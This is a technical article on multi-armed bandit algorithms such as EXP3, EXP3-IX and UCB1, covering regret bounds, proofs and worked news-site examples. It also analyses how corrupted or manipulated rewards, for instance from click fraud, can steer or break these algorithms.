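# Bandit algorithms under manipulated rewards: EXP3, UCB and the models between them

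## The bandit problem and the two ways of modelling rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one option from a fixed set and learns how well that option did, but not how the others would have done. The name comes from a gambler choosing which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play next. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who was thinking of clinical trials, in which a doctor must treat the next patient while still finding out which treatment works. Many current applications are online, such as placing advertisements, laying out web pages and recommending things to read.

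A news site can show one of several articles at the top of its front page. For each visitor, it chooses one and records whether the visitor clicks, but it never learns whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this as a running example. Each article is an *arm*, and K is the number of arms. Each visit is a round, and the number of rounds, T, is the *horizon*. A click is a reward of 1 and no click is a reward of 0, though in general a reward can be any number between 0 and 1.

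The problem is difficult because the algorithm must use the same visits to collect rewards and to learn which article is best. The site has to show article 2 some of the time to find out whether it is better than article 1, but if it keeps testing every article to the end, it wastes most of its visits on inferior ones.

### Regret

A count of clicks says little about an algorithm, since even a perfect one collects few clicks on a day of dull articles. Researchers therefore compare it with a benchmark. The *regret* of an algorithm is the total reward of the best single arm over all T rounds minus the total reward that the algorithm collected:

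regret = maxᵢ Σₜ x(i, t) − Σₜ x(aₜ, t)

Here x(i, t) is the reward of arm i in round t, and aₜ is the arm that the algorithm chose. If always showing article 3 would have brought 50,000 clicks and the site got 49,200, its regret is 800. This benchmark is fairly modest, because the algorithm competes with the best fixed choice, not with someone who guesses right for every visitor. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret), because the average shortfall per visit then shrinks towards zero. If regret is proportional to T ("linear" regret), the average shortfall stays constant.

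The rewards and the algorithm's choices may both be random, so regret may be too, and there are two ways to average it. The expected regret is the average shortfall against the arm that turns out best in hindsight. The *pseudo-regret* is found by averaging the shortfall against each fixed arm separately and taking the largest of these averages. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, so an upper bound on it is a weaker result than the same bound on expected regret.

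Pseudo-regret and expected regret differ when, for example, a site chooses between two articles that both have a click rate of 50%. The pseudo-regret is zero whatever the site does, because neither article is better on average. Over a million visits, however, the luckier article would collect on average about 280 clicks more than the expected 500,000 if shown at every visit. The expected regret is therefore about 280, and no algorithm can avoid it. This noise grows with √T, which is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret when rewards are random. But Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that a low pseudo-regret can hide occasional runs with very large regret, if runs with negative regret offset them.

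Many papers use losses instead of rewards. The loss of a round is 1 minus its reward, so a click has a loss of 0 and a missed click has a loss of 1. Regret is then the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best arm. This equals the regret computed from rewards, because each total loss is T minus the corresponding total reward, and the T cancels.

### Fixed distributions or arbitrary sequences

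In the *stochastic* model, each arm has a fixed probability distribution that the algorithm does not know. Whenever the algorithm chooses an arm, the environment draws a reward from that arm's distribution, independently of all earlier rounds. For the news site, this means that every article has a fixed click rate. The *gap* Δ of an arm is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own. Pseudo-regret is the sum over all arms of the gap times the expected number of times the algorithm chooses that arm. With click rates of 5%, 4% and 2%, the gaps are 0, 0.01 and 0.03. A site that shows the second article 20,000 times and the third 5,000 times then has a pseudo-regret of 200 + 150 = 350 clicks.

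This is an idealisation, though a defensible one. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which deals with the main news panel on Yahoo's front page, treats visits and click probabilities as approximately independent and identically distributed. But Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) note in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* that a recommender for the same panel has to track stories whose appeal fades.

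The *adversarial* model drops the distributions and allows rewards to be any numbers between 0 and 1, in any order. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets what each machine would pay in each round. The owner can cause regret by making a machine pay just when the gambler is playing another one. Setting every payment to zero would cause no regret, since even the best machine would pay nothing, and it would drive the gamblers away.

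An owner who sets the rewards can always defeat an algorithm that uses no randomness. With two arms, the owner can compute which arm the algorithm will choose next, give it a reward of 0 and give the other arm 1. The algorithm collects nothing in T rounds, while the rewards of the two arms add up to T, so one of them was worth at least T/2. Any algorithm with a useful guarantee in this model therefore draws its arms at random, so the owner cannot foresee the draw even if he knows the probabilities. The model also applies when nobody is manipulating the rewards. For example, click rates that drift with the news cycle are an arbitrary sequence, and a guarantee for all sequences covers them.

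An *oblivious adversary* fixes all rewards in advance, while an *adaptive adversary* sets each round's rewards based on the arms the algorithm chose earlier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning in the adaptive case. The benchmark is what article 3 would have earned on the rewards that actually occurred, but those rewards depended on the algorithm's choices and might have been different if the site had always shown article 3.

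In a version of their example, nobody clicks on anything after the first round if the site shows article 1 to the first visitor, but every later visitor clicks if it starts with any other article. A site that starts with article 1 has zero regret, because all articles did equally badly in the rounds that took place, even though any other start would have brought T − 1 more clicks. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the algorithm with what a fixed arm would actually have earned, and they prove that no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, avoids the difficulty by assuming an oblivious adversary from the start.

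### How low regret can go

With stochastic rewards, the best achievable pseudo-regret is roughly the sum of log T / Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is the gap between an arm's mean reward and the best arm's. An algorithm needs about log T / Δ² trials of an inferior arm to distinguish its mean from the best arm's, and each trial adds Δ to the pseudo-regret. Slivkins proves that UCB, an algorithm that favours arms with a high average reward or few trials so far, attains this rate. Lai and Robbins published a lower bound in 1985 showing that no algorithm that does well on every stochastic problem can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

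With arbitrary rewards, the best achievable regret rate is about √(KT). To prove that no lower rate is possible, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use an example in which every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one arm whose probability is higher by √(K/T). Any algorithm will try at least one arm no more than T/K times, which is too few to reveal so small an advantage. If that arm is the better one, the algorithm loses √(K/T) in almost every round, or about √(KT) in total. These rewards are stochastic, so the two models have the same worst case up to constants. The stochastic model allows a much better rate when the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are not tiny.

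For two articles and T = 1,000,000 visits the formulas give the following numbers of clicks, with constant factors left out:

| Gap Δ | log T / Δ | √(KT) | Lost by always showing the worse article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 138 | 1,414 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,382 | 1,414 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 13,816 | 1,414 | 1,000 |

At a gap of 0.1, the stochastic rate is about a tenth of the adversarial one. At 0.01 the two are about equal. At 0.001 neither formula gives a useful bound, since both allow more regret than the worst possible play could produce. The constants can also favour the stochastic rate considerably for rare events such as clicks. For a service that runs for years, how each rate grows with T probably matters more than the gap or the constants. From one million visits to a hundred million, log T rises by a third and √(KT) rises tenfold.

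### Contexts and experts

Real sites have some information about each visitor, such as location or reading history. A contextual bandit algorithm receives this information, called the *context*, before choosing an arm. Since no one article suits everybody, the benchmark changes from the best arm to the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an arm to every context. Li and colleagues designed LinUCB for this setting. It extends UCB by assuming that an article's expected reward is a linear function of features of the visitor and the article. On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, it achieved 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm without contexts. Another approach assumes nothing about how contexts relate to rewards. It starts from a list of *experts*, each of which uses any method to recommend an arm, or a set of probabilities over arms, in every round. EXP4 is the classic algorithm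 for achieving low regret against the best expert on the list.

### An attacker between the algorithm and its rewards

Both models have two parties, the algorithm and the environment that produces the rewards. Manipulated feedback adds an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) calls the environment "the world", the bandit algorithm "Bob" and the attacker "Alice". Bob chooses an arm, the world generates a reward, and Alice may change it before it reaches Bob, who does not know that she exists. The reward before the change is the *clean reward*, and the value that the algorithm receives is the *observed reward*. This set-up reflects large services, where separate systems often select an article, collect the click and update the algorithm, and someone can tamper with the data as it passes between them.

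An attacker can also manipulate rewards without access to those systems. In click fraud, an example given by Lykouris and colleagues, a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it. The advertisement then looks unattractive, and the algorithm shows a competitor's instead. Fake reviews can do the same to a restaurant on a recommendation site. Data can also be misleading without malice, as when building work next door makes a restaurant temporarily less pleasant and lowers its ratings.

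In all these cases most of the data still follows a stable pattern, and neither model fits well. The stochastic model assumes that every reward is genuine, and UCB, which bases most of its decisions on a few early observations, can end up with linear regret after a small number of false rewards. The adversarial model allows any reward to be manipulated. EXP3, the standard algorithm for it, withstands false rewards but cannot exploit the fact that most of the rewards are genuine.

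The owner of the rigged casino at worst wants to make regret large, but the attacker in Jun and colleagues also wants the algorithm to choose a particular arm. For example, the attacker might want to show readers in one political camp articles that reinforce or change their opinions, or to steer most patients in a trial towards one treatment.

Manipulation does not always show up in an algorithm's regret. Suppose article A has a click rate of 5% and article B has one of 4%, but an attacker deletes half of A's clicks before the algorithm receives them. A now appears to have a click rate of 2.5%, so an algorithm that settles on B is acting sensibly on the data it has. Its *observed regret*, which uses the altered rewards, stays low, while its *clean regret*, which uses the real clicks, comes to about 10,000 clicks over a million visits. Whether a bandit algorithm keeps its regret low is therefore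 a separate question from whether someone else can decide what it chooses.

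## How EXP3 and EXP4 guarantee low regret on any reward sequence

### Why the algorithm has to randomise

With two arms, an adversary who can predict a deterministic algorithm, one that uses no randomness, forces a regret of at least T/2. With K arms he can do even more damage by giving the arm about to be chosen a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0. The algorithm's total loss is then T, while the losses of all K arms together also add up to T, so at least one arm has a total of T/K or less. The regret is therefore at least

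T − T/K = T(1 − 1/K)

For ten articles and a million visits, this comes to 900,000. The adversary can simulate the algorithm beforehand and write down the whole reward sequence, so an oblivious adversary is enough. UCB with a fixed tie-breaking rule is deterministic, so some reward sequence gives it linear regret.

Random draws take away this advantage. If the algorithm picks each of ten arms with probability 1/10, a loss of 1 on any one arm adds only 0.1 to its expected loss. But an algorithm that always draws uniformly learns nothing, so the probabilities have to shift towards arms that have done well. The algorithm becomes nearly predictable again if they shift too fast, and goes on choosing poor arms if they shift too slowly.

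### How EXP3 works

EXP3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, who had in mind a sender repeatedly choosing a route for data packets through a network whose delays follow no stable distribution. The version below works with losses and is slightly simpler than theirs. EXP3 keeps a weight for each arm, starting at 1, and has one setting, the *learning rate* η. Each round has four steps:

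1. EXP3 gives each arm a probability p equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights.
2. It draws an arm from these probabilities and observes that arm's loss ℓ.
3. It estimates the loss of every arm in this round. The estimate is ℓ/p for the arm it drew and 0 for all the others.
4. It multiplies each arm's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), which leaves the weights of the other arms as they were.

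An arm's weight is thus always e^(−η × its total estimated loss), so one arm becomes much more likely to be chosen than another once their total estimated losses differ by several times 1/η.

The division by p in step 3 is *importance weighting*, which makes up for the rounds in which EXP3 did not choose the arm. The estimate is ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, the true loss. For example, if an arm has a loss of 0.5 and EXP3 chooses it with probability 0.01, the estimate is 50 when EXP3 chooses the arm and 0 when it does not. A small p makes the estimate very noisy, because the average of its square is ℓ²/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks.

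The table shows three visits to a site with two articles, A and B. A missed click counts as a loss of 1, and η is 0.5.

| Visit | Chance of A / B | Shown | Click | Estimated loss of the article shown | Weights of A / B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 / 0.500 | A | no | 1 / 0.500 = 2.00 | 0.368 / 1 |
| 2 | 0.269 / 0.731 | B | yes | 0 | 0.368 / 1 |
| 3 | 0.269 / 0.731 | A | no | 1 / 0.269 = 3.72 | 0.057 / 1 |

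After the third visit, A's chance has fallen to 5.4%. Its second missed click counted for almost twice as much as the first because EXP3 was less likely to show A by then. A third would count as about 18 missed clicks. A learning rate of 0.5 is far too high in practice. For a million visits, the theory recommends about 0.0008, at which the first missed click lowers A's chance only from 50% to 49.96%.

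### Why the regret stays below √(2TK ln K)

The proof tracks W, the sum of all weights, which starts at K and shrinks as losses come in. If the algorithm suffers large losses, W must shrink a lot, but W can never be smaller than the weight of the best arm. Combining these upper and lower bounds on W gives a bound on the regret.

Write p(i, t) for the probability of arm i in round t and ℓ̂(i, t) for its estimated loss. In one round W changes by the factor

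W(t+1) / W(t) = Σᵢ p(i, t) e^(−η ℓ̂(i, t))

For any x that is zero or positive, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Losses must therefore not be negative, and the factor is then at most

1 − η Σᵢ p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t) + (η²/2) Σᵢ p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t)²

In the first sum only the drawn arm has a non-zero estimate, and its p cancels the division by p. The sum is therefore exactly the loss that the algorithm suffered in this round. Taking logarithms, using ln(1 + x) ≤ x and adding up all rounds gives an upper limit on ln W at the end:

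ln W(T+1) ≤ ln K − η × (algorithm's total loss) + (η²/2) Σₜ Σᵢ p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t)²

There is also a lower limit. W includes the weight of every arm k, so ln W(T+1) is at least −η L̂(k), where L̂(k) is arm k's total estimated loss. Putting the two limits together and dividing by η gives

algorithm's total loss − L̂(k) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ p(i, t) ℓ̂(i, t)²

So far everything holds on every single run. The last step takes averages. L̂(k) becomes arm k's true total loss, provided that the adversary settles the losses of a round before EXP3 draws its arm. (If someone can alter the loss after seeing the draw, importance weighting is no longer right on average, as a later section explains.) In the double sum, ℓ̂² has the average ℓ²/p, and multiplying by p leaves ℓ². If no loss exceeds 1, each round adds at most K, and so

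pseudo-regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηTK/2

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. If the horizon T is known, the best choice is η = √(2 ln K / (TK)), which makes the two terms equal and gives the bound √(2TK ln K). For K = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,665 clicks.

The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They may depend on the arms that EXP3 drew in earlier rounds, but then the bound applies only to pseudo-regret. Against an oblivious adversary, the bound also applies to expected regret, because the best arm is the same on every run. The losses in the bound are the ones EXP3 observes, so an attacker who alters them can steer the algorithm while the bound still holds.

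The √T bound depends on weighting each arm's squared estimate by p, the probability of choosing that arm, which cancels the 1/p in the squared estimate's expected value. A rarely chosen arm has very noisy estimates, but it also has little influence on the algorithm's behavior. Orabona first gives a cruder proof that bounds the largest squared estimate and forces some uniform exploration to keep it finite. This gives regret of order T^(3/4), which is far worse than √T.

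If EXP3 observed the losses of all arms after each round, it would not need to estimate them. The double sum would then add at most 1 per round instead of K, and the same proof would give a regret bound of √(2T ln K). Observing only one loss per round therefore makes the bound √K times larger, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also notes. With two arms, the bound rises only from 1,177 to 1,665, but with a hundred arms it becomes ten times larger.

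A site that does not know T in advance can lower the learning rate over time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that setting η = √(ln K / (tK)) in round t guarantees regret of at most 2√(TK ln K), or about 2,355 clicks in the example. Their lower bound for all algorithms is √(TK)/20, or about 71 clicks. Most of the gap between 71 and 1,665 comes from constant factors. EXP3's bound exceeds the optimal growth rate only by a factor of √(ln K), which the Tsallis-INF algorithm, covered in a later section, removes.

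Auer and colleagues' original version of EXP3 works with rewards and mixes a small amount of uniform exploration into the probabilities. Later work found that the bound on average regret doesn't require this mixing. The original bound, 2.63√(gK ln K), has a worse constant, but g can be any upper limit on the best arm's total reward, so the bound can be much lower when rewards are rare. If a news site's best article has a click rate of 5%, it collects about 50,000 clicks in a million visits, and with g = 50,000 the bound is about 692 clicks. The site has to know such a limit beforehand, since EXP3 uses it to set its exploration.

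### EXP4 and expert advice

EXP4, from the same paper, is designed to do nearly as well as the best of N experts rather than the best arm. It keeps one weight per expert and uses these weights to average the arm probabilities that the experts recommend. Like EXP3, it draws an arm from the resulting distribution, observes the loss and divides it by the arm's probability. It then multiplies the result by the probability each expert gave that arm to estimate the expert's loss, and lowers the expert's weight more when the estimate is larger.

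Suppose there are three experts with equal weights. The first recommends article A to everybody, the second recommends A to visitors on phones and B to the rest, and the third chooses A or B with equal probability. For a visitor on a phone, the experts' probabilities for A are 1, 1 and 0.5, so EXP4 shows A with probability 0.833. If it shows A and the visitor does not click, A's estimated loss is 1/0.833 = 1.2. EXP4 then uses this one visit to update all three experts, adding 1.2 to the estimated losses of the first two and 0.6 to that of the third.

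The proof needs two changes. The sum of weights now starts at N, so ln N replaces ln K. The double sum contains the squared estimated losses of experts instead of arms. An expert's estimated loss is an average over arms, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so each round still adds at most K. The result is

pseudo-regret against the best expert ≤ √(2TK ln N)

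For two articles and a million visits, the bound is about 3,035 clicks with ten experts, 5,257 with a thousand and 7,434 with a million. The number of experts has little effect because each observation is used to evaluate all of them at once, and the noise in the estimates depends only on the number of arms.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. EXP4 uses every expert's advice and updates every weight in each round. If a site records ten yes-or-no facts about each visitor, there are 1,024 types of visitor and 2^1024 policies for showing one of two articles. With all of these policies as experts, the regret bound is about 53,000 clicks, which is still useful if the best policy gains much more than that, but no computer can store a separate weight for each policy. In practice the list of experts must be much shorter, and low regret is of little use if every expert on it is poor.

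### Average regret and single runs

The bound of 1,665 clicks applies to regret averaged over EXP3's random draws. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) proves that for EXP3 and a large class of related algorithms with ordinary importance weighting, the variance of the regret is typically of order T², the worst possible order when losses lie between 0 and 1. Pogodin and Lattimore suspect that few people in the field appreciate how severe the problem is.

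An example with two arms and a million rounds shows how an average can hide this. Arm 1 has a loss of 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Arm 2 has a loss of about 0.3 in the first half and 0 in the second, so its total loss is lower, at about 150,000 against 500,000. During the first half, EXP3 moves towards arm 1 because it has the lower loss so far. Each draw of arm 2 makes its probability smaller and its next loss estimate larger, until the probability collapses, reaching about one in eight million for some losses near 0.3.

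On most runs EXP3 does not draw arm 2 again in the first half. When the losses change, arm 1's estimated loss rises by 1 per round, and after about 19,000 rounds EXP3 switches to arm 2. Because it has done well in both halves, its regret is about *minus* 130,000. On roughly one run in twenty, EXP3 does draw arm 2 once more. That draw adds 0.3 × 8,000,000 = 2.4 million to arm 2's estimated loss, and arm 1's estimated loss cannot reach that level in the half million rounds that remain. EXP3 therefore stays with arm 1 to the end, and its regret is about 350,000. The average regret over all runs is still well below zero, so the guarantee holds.

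To limit the regret of single runs, the algorithm must keep its estimates close to the true rewards. EXP3.P, which Auer and colleagues proposed, chooses uniformly in a fraction γ of the rounds, so every arm has a probability of at least γ/K. It also estimates rewards rather than losses and adds a bonus of β/p to each arm's estimate in every round, whether or not it chose the arm. The bonus is largest for arms with a low probability p of being chosen, which lets an arm recover from one unlucky draw. With these bonuses, an arm's estimated total is, with high probability, not much below its true total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with suitable settings the regret is at most 5.15√(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 1%, this bound is about 16,800.

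Such a bound also limits expected regret against an adaptive adversary, where the average bound for EXP3 covers only pseudo-regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi average over all values of δ to bound EXP3.P's expected regret, which gives about 7,800 in the same example.

The drawback of EXP3.P is its forced exploration. If nine of ten arms are bad, it keeps returning to them at a steady rate long after it has found the good one. Many researchers believed that this was unavoidable. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proved that it is not, with an algorithm that differs from EXP3 in one place. EXP3-IX divides the observed loss by p + γ instead of p:

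ℓ̂ = ℓ / (p + γ), with γ = η/2

IX stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". The change is negligible for an arm that the algorithm often chooses. A rarely chosen arm gets a loss estimate that is too low on average, so it looks better than it is and keeps a somewhat higher probability of being chosen. No single estimate can exceed 1/γ, which is about 2,400 for two arms and a million rounds. In the example above, drawing arm 2 at a probability of one in eight million would add about 720 to its estimated loss instead of 2.4 million.

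Neu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's total estimated loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ). Because of the extra γ in the denominator, the average of e raised to the power 2γ times this excess never rises from one round to the next, so it stays at or below 1. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that this happens for any of the K arms is at most δ. The rest of the proof is the same as for EXP3. If the algorithm's settings can depend on δ, the leading term of the regret bound is 2√(2TK ln(K/δ)), or about 9,200 in the example, compared with 16,800 for EXP3.P. The same change turns EXP4 into EXP4-IX, whose bound has ln(N/δ) in place of ln(K/δ).

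Neu also compared EXP3, EXP3.P and EXP3-IX on ten arms over a million rounds. Eight arms had a mean loss of 0.5 throughout and the ninth 0.4. The tenth started at 0.6 and dropped to 0.1 halfway, which made it the best arm overall. Neu ran each algorithm 50 times at learning rates from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended one. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P, and it adapted to the change in the tenth arm much more reliably than EXP3 did. In several experiments EXP3-IX drew every arm roughly √T times, although nothing in the algorithm forces it to.

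### The price when rewards are stochastic

If every article has a fixed click rate, a site that uses EXP3 gets little of the benefit of that stability. With two articles whose click rates differ by Δ, the difference between their estimated total losses grows by Δ per visit on average. Ignoring the noise in the estimates, the odds that EXP3 shows the better article after t visits are e^(ηΔt) to 1, where η is the learning rate. At the recommended learning rate and a gap of 0.1, EXP3 needs about 28,000 visits to reach odds of ten to one.

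Until then the site loses Δ clicks each time it shows the worse article. The total over all visits is (ln 2)/η, or about 833 clicks, regardless of Δ, because a larger gap loses more clicks per mistake but shortens the learning period by the same factor. EXP3 therefore hardly benefits from an easy problem, whereas the stochastic rate of log T / Δ is 138 at a gap of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

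The two rates are consistent because they cover different settings. Auer and colleagues explain that logarithmic regret applies when the reward distributions stay fixed as T grows, while their own bound also covers cases where the gap between the arms shrinks as T grows, as in the proof of the √(KT) lower bound. EXP3 must handle such cases, as well as adversaries who change the losses halfway, so it shifts toward the better arm slowly even when the evidence is clear. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call it a safe choice when there is reason to believe that the rewards are poorly modeled as independent draws from fixed distributions.

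### What a comparison with one fixed arm leaves out

An algorithm can have low regret on any sequence and still adapt poorly to change. Suppose the first 500,000 visitors would click only on article A and the next 500,000 only on article B. Always showing either article would bring 500,000 clicks, so an algorithm that collects 500,000 has zero regret, even though switching once at the halfway point would bring a million. Variants of EXP3 can compete with sequences of choices that switch arms a limited number of times. In each round, Neu's EXP3-SIX divides a small part of the total weight equally among all arms, so that no arm's weight becomes too small to recover. For one switch, two arms and a million rounds, the leading term of its regret bound is about 22,300.

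The comparison with a fixed arm also misleads when the adversary is adaptive, which is why Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret. Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ. Then

policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₖ Σₜ ℓₜ(k, …, k)

where E stands for the average over the algorithm's draws. The second sum is arm k's total loss when the algorithm chooses it from the start.

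Suppose an adversary punishes the player in every later round for choosing arm 1 first. EXP3's ordinary regret is then zero. But EXP3 chooses arm 1 first with probability 1/K, so its expected policy regret is (T − 1)/K, or about 500,000 for two arms and a million rounds. No algorithm can guarantee lower policy regret, because some arm must have a probability of at least 1/K in the first round, and the adversary can punish that choice instead.

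Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary aimed at EXP3. It runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each arm's loss equal to the algorithm's current probability of choosing that arm. EXP3's probabilities then settle close to uniform, and with two arms it loses about half a click per round, or 500,000 clicks over a million rounds. If the site always showed article A instead, the adversary's copy would lower A's probability in response to its losses, so A's loss per round would soon be close to zero and its total would be only about 833 clicks.

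Low policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m choices. The algorithm divides the game into blocks, plays one arm throughout each block, and gives EXP3 the block's average loss as if it came from a single round. Choices from earlier blocks can affect only the first m rounds of a block, so the losses in the remaining rounds are the ones the arm gives when played constantly. With blocks of suitable length, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. For two arms, a million rounds and an adversary who remembers one choice, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the leading term of the bound is about 43,000. The result does not cover an adversary who remembers the whole game.

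## Why a few false rewards can ruin UCB

### The UCB1 rule and its guarantee

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The standard version, UCB1, comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It tries each arm once and from then on always chooses the arm with the highest *index*:

index of arm i in round t = average reward of arm i so far + √(2 ln t / Nᵢ)

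Here Nᵢ is the number of times UCB1 has chosen arm i. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In round 1,000 it is 1.18 for an arm chosen 10 times and 0.17 for an arm chosen 500 times. An arm's bonus shrinks each time UCB1 chooses it and grows very slowly in rounds when UCB1 chooses another arm.

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. If N rewards between 0 and 1 each have mean μ, their average falls short of μ by c or more with probability at most e^(−2Nc²), and the same limit applies to overshooting. With c = √(2 ln t / N), this probability is e^(−4 ln t) = 1/t⁴. UCB1 can choose an inferior arm in round t only if at least one of these statements is true:

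1. The best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
2. The inferior arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
3. The inferior arm's bonus is more than half the gap Δ.

If all three statements are false, the best arm's index is above its true mean and the inferior arm's index is below that mean, so UCB1 chooses the best arm. The third statement becomes false once the inferior arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials. The first two are so improbable that, over all rounds and all possible numbers of trials, they add at most π²/3 trials of the inferior arm on average. Multiplying the expected number of trials by the gap Δ gives a pseudo-regret of at most 8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ for each inferior arm. For two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,106. The actual pseudo-regret is nearer 250, because the two indices balance when the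 inferior arm has had about 2,500 trials.

The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound requires the assumption about the data. Auer and colleagues note that an arm's rewards need not be fully independent, as long as each has mean μ regardless of the earlier rewards. A false reward violates even this weaker condition, so the bound no longer limits how often the first two statements are true.

### 111 false rewards in a million rounds

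Suppose the two arms are A (mean 0.6) and B (mean 0.5), each reward is 0 or 1, and an attacker replaces every reward of A with 0. A's average is then 0, so its index is just its bonus. After 111 trials of A, that bonus is at most √(2 × 13.8 / 111) ≈ 0.499, even in the last round. B's average is close to 0.5, and its bonus keeps its index above 0.5. UCB1 therefore never chooses A more than 111 times. The table shows the course of the attack if B's average is exactly 0.5.

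| Rounds played | Times UCB1 has chosen A | Reward removed by the attacker | Regret on the clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 22 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 38 | 994 |
| 100,000 | 87 | 52 | 9,991 |
| 1,000,000 | 109 | 65 | 99,989 |

The final regret is about 90 times the bound that UCB guarantees for unmanipulated rewards. The guarantee is sound. Without manipulation, an arm with a mean of 0.6 would produce 111 zeros in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the proof can neglect such events.

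Any sensible algorithm avoids an arm that seems to give no reward, but UCB1 does so after very little evidence and then rarely tries the arm again. Between round 100,000 and round 1,000,000, it tries A only 22 times. Its low regret on unmanipulated rewards depends on making so few trials, because an algorithm with logarithmic regret can try an arm that looks inferior only about log T / Δ² times. Lykouris and colleagues point out that when so few trials are spread over so many rounds, there must be a long stretch that contains only a constant number of them. An attacker can falsify the arm's rewards before that stretch and expect the algorithm to see very few true ones during it.

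In the table, the attacker has to stay active to the end because UCB1 occasionally returns to A. If the attack stopped at round 100,000, UCB1 would soon try A again. On average, an honest reward raises A's mean reward by more than it shrinks its bonus, so A would quickly recover.

An attacker who wants to leave early can start by setting the rewards of both arms to zero. UCB1 then alternates between them, and after 222 rounds each arm has 111 zeros. The attacker then falsifies only A's rewards until B's index is clearly higher, which takes perhaps another 30 rounds. By then A has enough zeros that UCB1 will not choose it again in the million rounds. The attacker has removed about 125 units of reward in the first 250 rounds, and the regret is again about 100,000. To keep UCB1 from choosing A for ten million rounds, the attacker needs to falsify only 18 more of A's rewards.

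### Elimination cannot recover at all

UCB1 would eventually return to A, because an ignored arm's bonus grows without limit as t grows. *Active arm elimination*, which Lykouris and colleagues describe as an alternative presentation of UCB, removes arms permanently. It plays all remaining arms in turn and puts a confidence interval around each arm's average, with a half-width of order √(log T / n) after n trials of that arm. It removes an arm when that arm's interval lies entirely below another's.

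With a half-width of √(ln(2KT/δ) / n), a failure probability δ of 1% and honest rewards, the algorithm needs about 7,900 trials of each arm to establish that A is better than B. If an attacker sets A's rewards to zero, B appears better by 0.5, and the algorithm removes A after 317 trials of each arm, by round 634. If the attacker also raises B's rewards to 1, the algorithm removes A by round 160. It then plays B forever, so no honest reward from A can correct the mistake. In general, an attacker can remove the best arm by corrupting the first rounds, of order log T.

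### Shifting means without an attacker

UCB can also fail when nobody tampers with the rewards. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) tested several algorithms on arms whose means all rise and fall together. The environment alternates between two kinds of phase, and each phase is 1.6 times as long as the one before. In one kind, the best arm has a mean loss of 0 and every other arm has a mean loss of Δ. In the other, the best arm has a mean loss of 1 − Δ and every other arm has a mean loss of 1. The same arm is therefore always best, and by the same gap. Zimmert and Seldin varied the gap and the number of arms, and ran each setting 100 times for ten million rounds.

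UCB1 and Thompson sampling both had almost linear regret. Thompson sampling is a randomised algorithm that keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each and chooses the arm with the highest value. EXP3 and the other algorithms designed to withstand adversarial rewards were almost unaffected. When the means stayed fixed, however, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested.

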